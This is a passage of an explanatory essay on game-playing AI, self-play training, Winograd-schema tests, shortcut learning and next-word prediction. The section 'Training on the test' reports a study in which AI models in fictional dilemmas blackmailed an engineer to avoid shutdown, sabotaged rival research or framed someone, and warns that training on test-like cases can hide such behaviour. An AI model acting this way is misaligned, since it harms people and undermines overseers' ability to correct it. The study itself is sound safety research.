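If an action scores one point and the best estimate for the next screen is 10, the target is 10.9, and the program moves its old estimate a little toward that. Over millions of screens, these updates raise the estimates for the earlier actions that led to a reward. The program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score in 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because a player has to climb ladders and dodge a skull before reaching the first points, and random button-pressing almost never gets that far.

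AlphaGo combined networks of this kind with Monte Carlo tree search. It first learned to imitate the moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. According to Plaat, experts had thought that even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

### The self-play loop

AlphaGo's successors trained without human games. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure these programs share. The following example shows one round of it, using made-up numbers for a position with three legal moves.

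1. **Network.** A neural network takes the position as input and gives the three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. It also estimates who will win.
2. **Search.** The program looks ahead 50 times. Each time it picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers, which are the average result found so far and a bonus for moves that the network favours but the search has seldom tried. The second move keeps turning out well, so the program ends up trying the three moves 10, 35 and 5 times.
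3. **Improved target.** These counts become new probabilities of 20, 70 and 10 percent. They are usually better than the network's first guess, because looking ahead has exposed some of its mistakes.
4. **Retraining.** When the game is over, the program adjusts the network so that it would give something closer to 20, 70 and 10 percent in that position, and so that it predicts the actual winner. The better network then guides the next search.

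The exact rule for the third step is

target for a move = N^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of N^(1/T) over all legal moves)

where N is the number of times the search tried the move. When T is 1, the targets are simply the shares above. A smaller T favours the leading move more strongly. At 0.5, for example, the program squares the counts, and the targets become about 7, 91 and 2 percent.

AlphaZero started from random play and used this loop to beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. This went some way toward the chess McCarthy had asked for, in which better judgement replaces raw speed, although the training used an enormous amount of computing. MuZero's builders didn't give it the game's rules to use when looking ahead, so it learned its own model of what each move would lead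 to and used that model to search.

### What carried over

The loop needs a set of legal steps and a reliable way to tell whether the final result is a success, but not an opponent. In 2022 DeepMind treated the search for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers as a one-player game. Its program AlphaTensor, based on AlphaZero, found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in the arithmetic of zeros and ones where 1 + 1 = 0.

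AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, applied the method to mathematical proof. A move is one step of a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A language model suggests steps, a search tries them out, and the proofs that Lean accepts become new training material. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites AlphaProof's silver-medal standard there as a success for self-play. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some of the solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

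This is transfer of the second kind, in which people reuse a technique, since no Go network itself proved a theorem. AlphaProof also needed a language model already trained on a large amount of mathematics and computer code, which games had not provided.

### What did not carry over

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In 2017 a team at the company Vicarious, which included George, trained a later relative of the Atari agent until it played well, then moved the paddle slightly higher. The agent played far worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference. The paddle had always been at the same height in training, so the agent could score well without learning anything that would still hold when the height changed.

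A stranger failure appeared in KataGo, a free Go program that uses AlphaZero's method and plays better than any human. In 2022 a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program purely to find ways of beating it. This attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could beat the attacker in ordinary play. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a good amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but new versions of the attack still worked.

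Self-play probably caused the gap. A program that learns from its own games trains mainly on the positions it tends to reach, and KataGo had no reason to build or attack rings in this way. Its superhuman results were therefore good evidence of its skill in the kinds of games strong players play, but poor evidence that it could generally tell when stones are in danger.

A test made of many unfamiliar games would catch some of these failures. Schaul and colleagues proposed one, adapting a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

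intelligence = the sum, over all games, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the program's average reward in a game. K is the game's complexity, which they define as the length of its description in bits plus a term for the computing time needed to run it. A game with a K of 10 therefore counts eight times as much as one with a K of 13. They would pick the games at random, so nobody could prepare for them, and would give the program time to learn each game before scoring began. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games of 2026 follow a similar idea.

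Scores on a broad set of toy games do seem to roughly predict performance outside games. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that handle both images and text on 1,000 questions about toy games and 400 about real scenes, such as photographs and videos of furniture assembly. The correlation between the two scores was 0.935, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But the models ranged from very small ones to some of the strongest on the market, and scores on almost any two sensible tests would correlate across a range that wide. Scores for individual skills matched less closely. In noticing fine visual detail, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Qwen3.8-27B by 54 percent to 38 on the games but lost by 57 to 67 on the real scenes.

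The same study gave four models one worked game example before each real-world question to see whether it would help. Their accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points. A single unrelated example teaches a model little, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of longer training on games.

### Training language models on simple games

AlphaZero played tens of millions of games of chess and could still only play chess. Since 2025, several groups have instead taken language models, which already have some ability in many subjects, trained them on simple games and then tested them on mathematics. These experiments give more direct evidence than any chess match about whether simple games can build general ability.

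*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, a form of poker in which each player holds one of three cards. The model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only when the game ended. The researchers then tested it on eight benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), mostly in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

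| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A ten-point gain in mathematics from training on tic-tac-toe, poker and bargaining is surprising, and the controls rule out some mundane explanations. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse. Training against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the gains levelled off as the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. The researchers also used another language model to look for patterns in the written reasoning. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 percent of its games and 71 percent of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected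 values in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions.

However, the large gains all came from *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The last two models in the table had already had such training, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. *Stratagem* (2026), which describes a modified version of the method, also reports smaller gains from a model that already followed instructions, and attributes this to the model having less room to improve. That can't be the full explanation, because Llama started with the lowest score in the table and had plenty of room.

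Alternatively, the games may mostly have taught the base models to use abilities they already had, for example by reasoning at length and then stating an answer properly. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player choosing at random, which suggests that it often failed to make a valid move. After self-play it won 59.5 percent across six games, but an instruction-tuned comparison model won 57.6 percent.

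### Repeats and better controls

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the SPIRAL experiment independently, but it added a stage at the start. A larger model first played the games and wrote out its reasoning, and the smaller model learned to imitate it before any self-play. On 13 benchmarks, this first stage with SPIRAL's three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5 to 60.6. Imitating the same amount of the larger model's work on ordinary logic, tracking and mathematics problems raised it to 60.8. Self-play on the three games then added 1.9 points.

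Most of the benefit therefore came from the larger model's reasoning, and the three games were no better than other problems as a source of it. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8. The result closest to a failed replication came from a different starting model, Mistral-Nemo. The three games produced no gain at either stage (43.1 before, 42.7 and then 42.9 after), while the ordinary problems raised its score to 53.7.

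Li and colleagues did find one advantage for games. They had a language model write 26 new ones and checked them automatically. Training on these games gave a score of 62.5 with the same amount of material. Variety seemed to be the reason, since the score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. On mathematics, training on the new games gave a score of 45.7, compared with 40.6 for the ordinary problems, although 43 percent of those problems came from mathematics competitions. Some of the new games involve arithmetic, which may explain part of this difference.

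*R-Diverse* (2026) puts SPIRAL 4.4 points above the base model on seven mathematics benchmarks. This may not be an independent check, because several of the figures are identical to the original paper's figures for the poker-only version. *R-Diverse*'s own method, in which a model practises on problems it sets for itself, gained ten points on the same benchmarks.

A second line of work uses video games. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) took a model that handles pictures and trained it on Snake, in which two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten grid, and on a puzzle about whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Its average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7 to 50.6, while a rival model trained on mathematics problems scored 50.1. Mathematics scores did not improve when the researchers rewarded random moves in Snake instead of good ones, so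 the model needed correct feedback, not just practice in writing down its thoughts.

The game's instructions also mattered because they included mathematical hints, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical steps to it. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics score to 49.4 with the hints, but only to 48.0 without them, barely above the starting point. The largest gain, from 55 to 82 percent, was on questions about counting and arithmetic in pictures of simple objects. But all six rival models with extra training in reasoning also improved on those questions, by 10 to 29 points, so the gain was not unique to game training.

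Transfer between games was uneven too. The trained model doubled its score in Ms. Pac-Man without practising it, but its score in Breakout fell from nine to zero. *Game-RL* (2025), which trained four models on questions about game scenes, found gains of only 1.2 to 3.8 percent on games the models had not seen.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made the fairest comparison between games and other training material. They trained three copies of one small model in the same way, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems, and then tested each copy on 3,100 new reasoning puzzles.

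| Training | Score on the puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| Programming | 59.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 |
| Games | 63.5 |

Training on games beat training on mathematics by a small margin, between 0.4 and 2.0 points allowing for chance. The comparison may slightly favor games, because a game can produce a new level for every attempt, unlike a fixed mathematics problem. Some of the puzzles were also games. On harder tests of competition mathematics and software repair, the effects of the training were inconclusive.

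Molfetta and colleagues trained MuZero-style programs on four board games, turned the records of their searches into written explanations, and trained language models on these. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. But the same method with moves from a simple rule-following program raised it to 33.9, so nearly four-fifths of the gain did not depend on expert search. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve, and neither did a larger Qwen model that already reasoned at length before answering.

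Training on simple games can therefore improve a language model's scores in subjects that the games do not contain. The improvement is usually a few points when the model is already good at using what it knows. The largest gains come from base models, mostly Qwen models, and other kinds of training produce gains of about the same size. In all these experiments, the model had learned most of its general ability from text before it played any games.

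### The game or the method

Trained game programs have almost never been stepping stones, but the methods used to build them have transferred better. Deep Blue's evaluation function and AlphaZero's Go network are as useless outside their games as the table of stored moves in the grid-game example. Reinforcement learning and self-play moved from board games to video games and then to mathematics, and researchers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on any problem whose answer a computer can check.

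The games were still useful, because researchers could not easily have developed these methods without them. A learning procedure that needs millions of attempts and an exact score for each is easiest to build where attempts are easy to repeat and scores are exact. This is the benefit researchers expected when they compared games to fruit flies. Games also motivated further work, and Plaat notes that AlphaGo's victory led to many new companies and drew existing ones into AI research. But the methods are limited by their dependence on these conditions, and work best where an answer can be checked as reliably as a checkmate.

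How well a program played was a poor guide to how useful its method would be. Samuel's checkers program never came close to world-champion level, but later programs, including AlphaZero, built on its way of learning from play. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but the programs that mastered Go nineteen years later used neither its search method nor its chess knowledge.

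## Winograd schemas and how tests come to reward shortcuts

Programs in the Loebner contest could win by changing the subject, which a chess program cannot do. The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a language test that would be as easy to score as a game. Bawagan (2021) recounts that in 2014 Levesque complained that the Turing test makes deception a goal and so encourages research into "cheap tricks". He had already proposed a replacement in which a program only has to identify what a pronoun refers to.

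### One word changes the answer

Levesque's standard example is a pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second it means the suitcase. A pair like this, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to, is a *Winograd schema*. It is named after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair about town councillors and demonstrators when he wrote about SHRDLU. A program taking the test gets one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and chooses between the two nouns. It can't joke or dodge the question, and anyone can mark its answers.

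In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explained how the changed word was meant to defeat tricks. A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Since the organisers choose the version at random, the program will average 50 percent, no better than chance. Any other clue in the shared part of the sentence fails for the same reason. They called such questions "Google-proof" because they thought statistics from the web would not help either. "Big" and "small" appear in much the same contexts, so counting words would give a program no reason to switch its answer. They believed that to beat chance, a program would have to work out that things don't fit when the object is too big or the container too small.

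Pairing the sentences removes any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word, but not a link between the changed word and one of the answers. Levesque and colleagues warned about this with the example of a racecar that zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast (or so slow). People write about fast racecars much more often than fast school buses, so a program could answer correctly without considering which vehicle passed the other. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

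Schema writers had to spot such links by judgement, and they missed some. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection have this fault. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so the verb reveals the answer. But a program that used these obvious associations to get all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only about 57 percent.

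### From 58 percent to 90

The only contest based on the challenge took place at an AI conference in 2016. Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour, so the first round instead used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, many from children's books. Six programs entered, and the best, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58 percent. According to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers awarded no prize and did not hold the second round. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the facts needed for the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones.

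The first program to beat chance on the full set of 273 sentences used hand-written rules. Language models overtook it in the same year.

| Date | Program | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules plus searches for relevant facts | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Custom-built language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
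| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on 40,000 similar sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

People scored 92 percent on about half of the same sentences. Researchers often run the test on a language model by replacing the pronoun with each noun in turn and taking the version the model rates as more probable, without having to give it any facts about trophies.

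Some researchers had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could crack the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he reached 72.5 percent with BERT.

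Kocijan and colleagues conclude that Hofstadter was right. He was right that a program could pass the test without settling whether it understood, but only partly right about how. GPT-3 had no special training on schemas. It succeeded through a general method that also let it translate, summarise and answer questions.

### WinoGrande

By 2019 researchers suspected that the models were exploiting patterns that people couldn't see by reading the sentences. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such patterns automatically. They first paid crowd workers to write 77,000 new questions in pairs. Other workers checked the answers and rejected any question they could solve by word association alone, which left 53,000.

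The researchers used 6,000 of these to tune RoBERTa, which then turned each remaining question into a list of numbers summarising its content. They trained 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random sample of 10,000, and had every classifier predict the answers to the questions outside its sample. If at least three-quarters of the predictions for a question were right, the researchers treated it as too easy. They removed up to 500 such questions, trained new classifiers on the rest and repeated the process until few easy questions remained, which left about 12,300 questions in total.

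In one rejected pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can get both right by matching the positive word "exciting" with "loved" and the negative word "dull" with "ignored". Sakaguchi and colleagues kept a pair in which Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and "he" has less time to get ready for school in one version and more in the other. A program can't tell who "he" is just by sorting words into good and bad.

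People scored 94 percent on WinoGrande's filtered questions, and the best model at the time scored 79.1 percent. By 2021 a model called UNICORN had reached 91.3 percent after training on WinoGrande's own practice questions and other tests of common sense.

The filtering has at least two problems. It removes questions that were easy for RoBERTa, whether they were easy because the model had found a shortcut or because it had learned something true about the world. It also often removed only one sentence of a pair, and by Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56 percent of the surviving questions are unpaired. Those questions lose the original guarantee that a model relying on a clue in the pair's shared wording would score only 50 percent.

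Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues published the most recent broad comparison in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (November 2025). They gave several models three worked examples and then the English test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.6 and GPT-5 83.5. The researchers had switched off GPT-5's step-by-step reasoning and limited Gemini's, so the scores probably understate what those two models could do. All three models are now more than a year old. Scores on the test have little room left to rise. The researchers found that 89 of its 1,767 questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so a program that answered all the sound questions correctly and got half of the faulty ones would score about 97.5 percent.

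UNICORN beat GPT-5 by nearly eight points, although GPT-5 is a far more capable program. UNICORN had been trained on thousands of questions of the same kind, while GPT-5 had been given three.

### The verdict on the challenge

Davis and Morgenstern, two of Kocijan's co-authors, helped to create the challenge. They say that the questions were easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that a program would need common sense to work out what "it" means, because people use it to do so. They write that a model's success on the trophy sentence is "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards solving the larger problem.

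Their criticism is about *construct validity*, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. When validity is low, the score is poor evidence of whether a program has the ability. They were also judging the models of 2022, which often gave nonsensical answers to simple questions about physical objects.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still score as well when WinoGrande questions are reworded so that the missing word comes at the end. All ten models did worse. Llama 2 70B fell from 78 percent to 70, and the smallest Llama 2 from 69 to 58. Memorisation explained little of the drop, but part of it may come from a change in scoring. The researchers scored the original questions by comparing the probability of the words after the blank with each answer filled in, and the reworded ones by comparing the probabilities of the two answers.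 The study also covered only fairly old models with freely available weights.

In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) reached a similar conclusion about pronoun tests in general. Language models beat earlier programs on the standard tests, but they often failed after small changes to the context that would not make a person fail. Different tests also ranked the same models in different orders, which should not happen if the tests all measure one ability.

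### How a program learns a shortcut

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and in 900 of them the right answer is the longer one. The test writers caused this by accident, by taking more care over the right answers. A program that always picks the longer answer scores 90 percent without reading the questions. If the writers then edit the answers so that the longer one is right exactly half the time, the same program scores 50 percent.

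Most programs are less extreme, and use a mixture of ability and shortcuts. If a program really can answer a share *k* of the questions and relies on length for the rest, its score is

score = k + (1 − k) × c

where *c* is the share of questions in which the longer answer is right. The following table compares three programs.

| Program | Original test (c = 0.9) | Repaired test (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
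| Uses only length | 90% | 50% |
| Can answer half the questions, uses length for the rest | 95% | 75% |
| Ignores length, answers 85% correctly | 85% | 85% |

The program with the most ability comes last on the original test and first on the repaired one. Repairing the test lowers each program's score by 0.4 × (1 − k), so a program that drops 20 points was relying on length for half of the questions. Real tests are messier because nobody knows all their cues.

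Programs pick up such habits on their own during training, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors on a set of practice questions. The network can learn any pattern that helps. Length is much simpler to detect than meaning, so the network is likely to learn it first. After that, only one practice question in ten still produces an error, which leaves little pressure to learn anything harder, and a large network can memorise the exceptions. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. It is hard to notice because the same people usually write both the practice and test questions, so the shortcut works on both.

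Two experiments made the problem famous. Both used natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) hid the first sentence from the program. This should have made the task impossible, and always giving the most common answer would have scored about a third. But a simple program scored about 67 percent on one large dataset and 53 percent on another. Crowd workers had written the second sentences, and they often made a sentence contradict the first by adding a word like "nobody" or "never", which the program could use as a clue.

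The following year, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen) introduced HANS, a test designed to expose a different shortcut: assuming that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. This usually works on ordinary questions, but it fails when the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor". BERT scored 84 percent on the standard test. On HANS it was nearly always right when the second sentence did follow, but right less than a fifth of the time when it didn't.

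### Do the newest models still do it?

In February 2026 a simple question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Most chatbots recommended walking, apparently because the distance is short, even though the car has to be at the car wash. One evaluation found that only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

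Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The Model Says Walk* that even the right answer proves little. A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to give the more cautious answer. Someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card should walk, but a model with this tendency will still answer "drive".

The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit reverses the sensible answer. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The pairs resemble Winograd schemas, but the researchers gave each model both versions and scored them together. The score is how often a model chose the cautious option when it was necessary, minus how often it chose that option when it was unnecessary. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always chooses the cautious option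 scores 0.

| | Cautious when necessary | Cautious when unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the ordinary half of the test but came fourth of ten models once the other half was counted too. Nine of the ten scored below the human raters. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which their raters mostly agreed. The human score is also within the margin of error for four of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6. So the best models of mid-2026 still used shortcuts, but on a minority of questions, whereas BERT had relied on one for most of HANS.

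The old weakness also persisted on some questions. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46 percent of the time on average.

The same study shows how an unrepaired test can mislead people who are trying to fix a model. On Li and colleagues' earlier, looser set of questions, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. On the carefully matched pairs, the same instruction made it no better at detecting real constraints and slightly more likely to apply nonexistent ones.

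### Training on the test

If a model fails a test, its developers can train it on similar cases until it passes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measured the effect of such training. It tested behavior rather than ability, but a good score can mislead in the same way. In fictional workplace dilemmas, some AI models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests.

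The researchers generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, and trained the model on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. They then produced new responses in which the AI also discusses its values and explains its choice, and training on these cut the rate to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as many of these responses, the rate fell to about 1 percent.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but did not reduce it in Anthropic's separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

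The team had more success with conversations that looked quite different from the test, in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases had. The resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it, misbehaviour on the test rose to 19 percent.

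Giving reasons helped in both kinds of training, but reasons attached to test-like cases were not enough to improve the audit results. The difference between the advice and the test probably mattered too, since a model can't learn to recognise the test from conversations that don't resemble it. Most of these experiments used one or two Claude models, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. The audit covers a limited set of situations, so a model could in principle do well on it for the wrong reasons too.

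### When a shortcut costs more than the ability

Defenders of narrow tests reply that researchers can repair a test each time they find a shortcut, and programs then need a new and usually more complicated one. If the repairs continue and the questions become more varied, learning the tested ability may eventually be easier than learning all the shortcuts.

Arithmetic shows how widening a test can rule out a shortcut without making the real ability much harder to program. A program could pass a test on adding numbers from 0 to 99 by storing the answers to all 10,000 possible questions. For numbers of up to ten digits, it would have to store 100 billion billion answers, which no computer can do. The method children learn, adding one column at a time and carrying, takes no more instructions for ten digits than for two.

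Common sense, unlike arithmetic, may not follow a short rule, since nobody has found one. If it takes up to a million separate facts, as Minsky and Papert guessed, it is hard to distinguish from a huge number of good shortcuts, and a program with enough shortcuts might be as useful as one that "really" understands. The reply also assumes that tests can be repaired faster than programs can be trained to pass them. WinoGrande was a repaired test, but it came with tens of thousands of practice questions, and UNICORN's score shows how much practice can help. The puzzle test ARC, discussed in a later section, addresses this by giving each puzzle its own rule, so that memorised answers are useless.

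The best evidence for the reply in a particular case would be a score that does not fall much when someone else repairs the test after the model's training has ended. If shortcuts are becoming impractical, each new repair should lower new models' scores by less than the last, while people's scores stay about the same. Improvements should also appear on different-looking tests that the developers did not train for, such as Anthropic's audit. Gains on closely related tests are weaker evidence. Training on WinoGrande raised RoBERTa's scores on five other tests of common sense, but Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that this could mean the tests shared the same flaws.

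Ojastu and colleagues had specialists translate all of WinoGrande into Estonian, replacing names, foods and places with local ones and correcting the faulty questions. A model that relied on patterns in English wording, or on memorised English sentences, should have done much worse in Estonian. The five commercial models averaged 88.2 percent in English and 87.8 in Estonian, which is some evidence that they weren't relying on either. Four large open models fell from 80.3 percent to 74.8, but they may simply know less Estonian. The translation leaves the structure of the questions unchanged, so it can't rule out a shortcut based on meaning, such as matching good things with good outcomes, which would work in either language.

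## Next-word prediction in small language models

Every leading chatbot of 2026 began its training by predicting the next word of a text, which is the best evidence so far that work on a narrow task can lead to something general. The task resembles a toy problem because it has only one kind of question, and until about 2018 the best programs could write only a few readable sentences before they stopped making sense. But the questions come from everything people write about, so easy tricks soon stop helping.

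### The task and its loss

A language model reads the start of a text and gives each possible next word a probability. Its *loss* on a word is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A confident and correct prediction has a loss near zero, and the loss rises steeply as p gets smaller. Suppose a model reads the sentence "Rain made the road wet" one word at a time.

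| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| made | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| road | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| wet | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average loss is 1.73. Researchers often convert this to *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss, or 5.6. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely words each time. If a better model gave "wet" a probability of 0.8, the average loss would fall to 1.61 and the perplexity to 5. Real models predict tokens instead of whole words. Training adjusts the network a little at a time to lower its loss over a vast amount of text.

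A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a file can store likely words in fewer bits. The word "wet" takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and about a third of a bit at 0.8. The LessWrong commenter who put induction at the centre of machine intelligence in 2011 had this link in mind when he brought up the Hutter Prize. The builders of GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released in 2025, explained their work in the same way, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. A model that predicts unseen text well must have found some structure which that text shares with its training text.

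### Why a narrow task can need broad knowledge

Hutchens's joke entry in the 1996 Loebner contest chose each word by counting which words had followed the previous two. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion runs of three. Any collection of text contains only a tiny fraction of the longer runs, so counting stops working once the context is long enough to be informative. To do better, a program has to treat different contexts as alike in some useful way.

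Some of the patterns that help predict the next word are grammatical, but others are facts about the world. Knowing about containers helps predict the word after "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too". In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. Predicting that name well requires following the plot.

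Following the plot barely lowers a model's average loss, however. Suppose the novel has 100,000 words and a model understands the clues well enough to raise the probability of the right name from 10 percent to 90. Its loss on that word falls by 2.2, but its average loss over the book falls by only about 0.00002. A small model lowers its loss far more by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases, so it learns those first. This is shortcut learning again, except that ordinary text keeps supplying cases in which the shortcut fails. It also means that two models with nearly the same average loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

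In 2017, a small model gave an early sign that learning to predict text could produce more than fluent wording. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One number inside the network tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training used no labels for this. Fixing that number at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Training had produced a detector for the reviewer's opinion because that opinion helps to predict the next words.

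### From GPT-2 to chatbots

OpenAI then moved to the transformer, a new type of network that Google researchers had designed for translation, and made it steadily larger. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a network. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes it as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. It could also do a few things it hadn't been trained to do, but mostly badly. For example, it answered about 4 percent of the questions correctly on a test made from real Google searches.

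GPT-3 (2020), which Mitchell listed among her examples of supposed first steps, had 175 billion parameters and answered 15 percent of the questions. Including some worked examples in the prompt raised the figure to 30 percent without changing the network. The model had picked up the task from the prompt. This ability was new, and it was useful because one program could take on many tasks without separate training for each.

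Both were base models rather than chatbots. A base model continues a text, so it may follow a question with three more, as in an exam. OpenAI had people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, and used reinforcement learning to make highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. In tests the company reported in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this extra training to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Turning next-word prediction into a chatbot therefore also took reinforcement learning, which researchers had developed largely on games.

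### Who doubted it, and why

The oldest objection is from Noam Chomsky, who pointed out in 1957 that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had both presumably never occurred in English. He argued that a statistical model would therefore reject them equally, although any speaker can tell that the first is grammatical. This is true of a model that only counts whole sequences. But in 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tried a small model that grouped words by how people use them, and it gave the grammatical version about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

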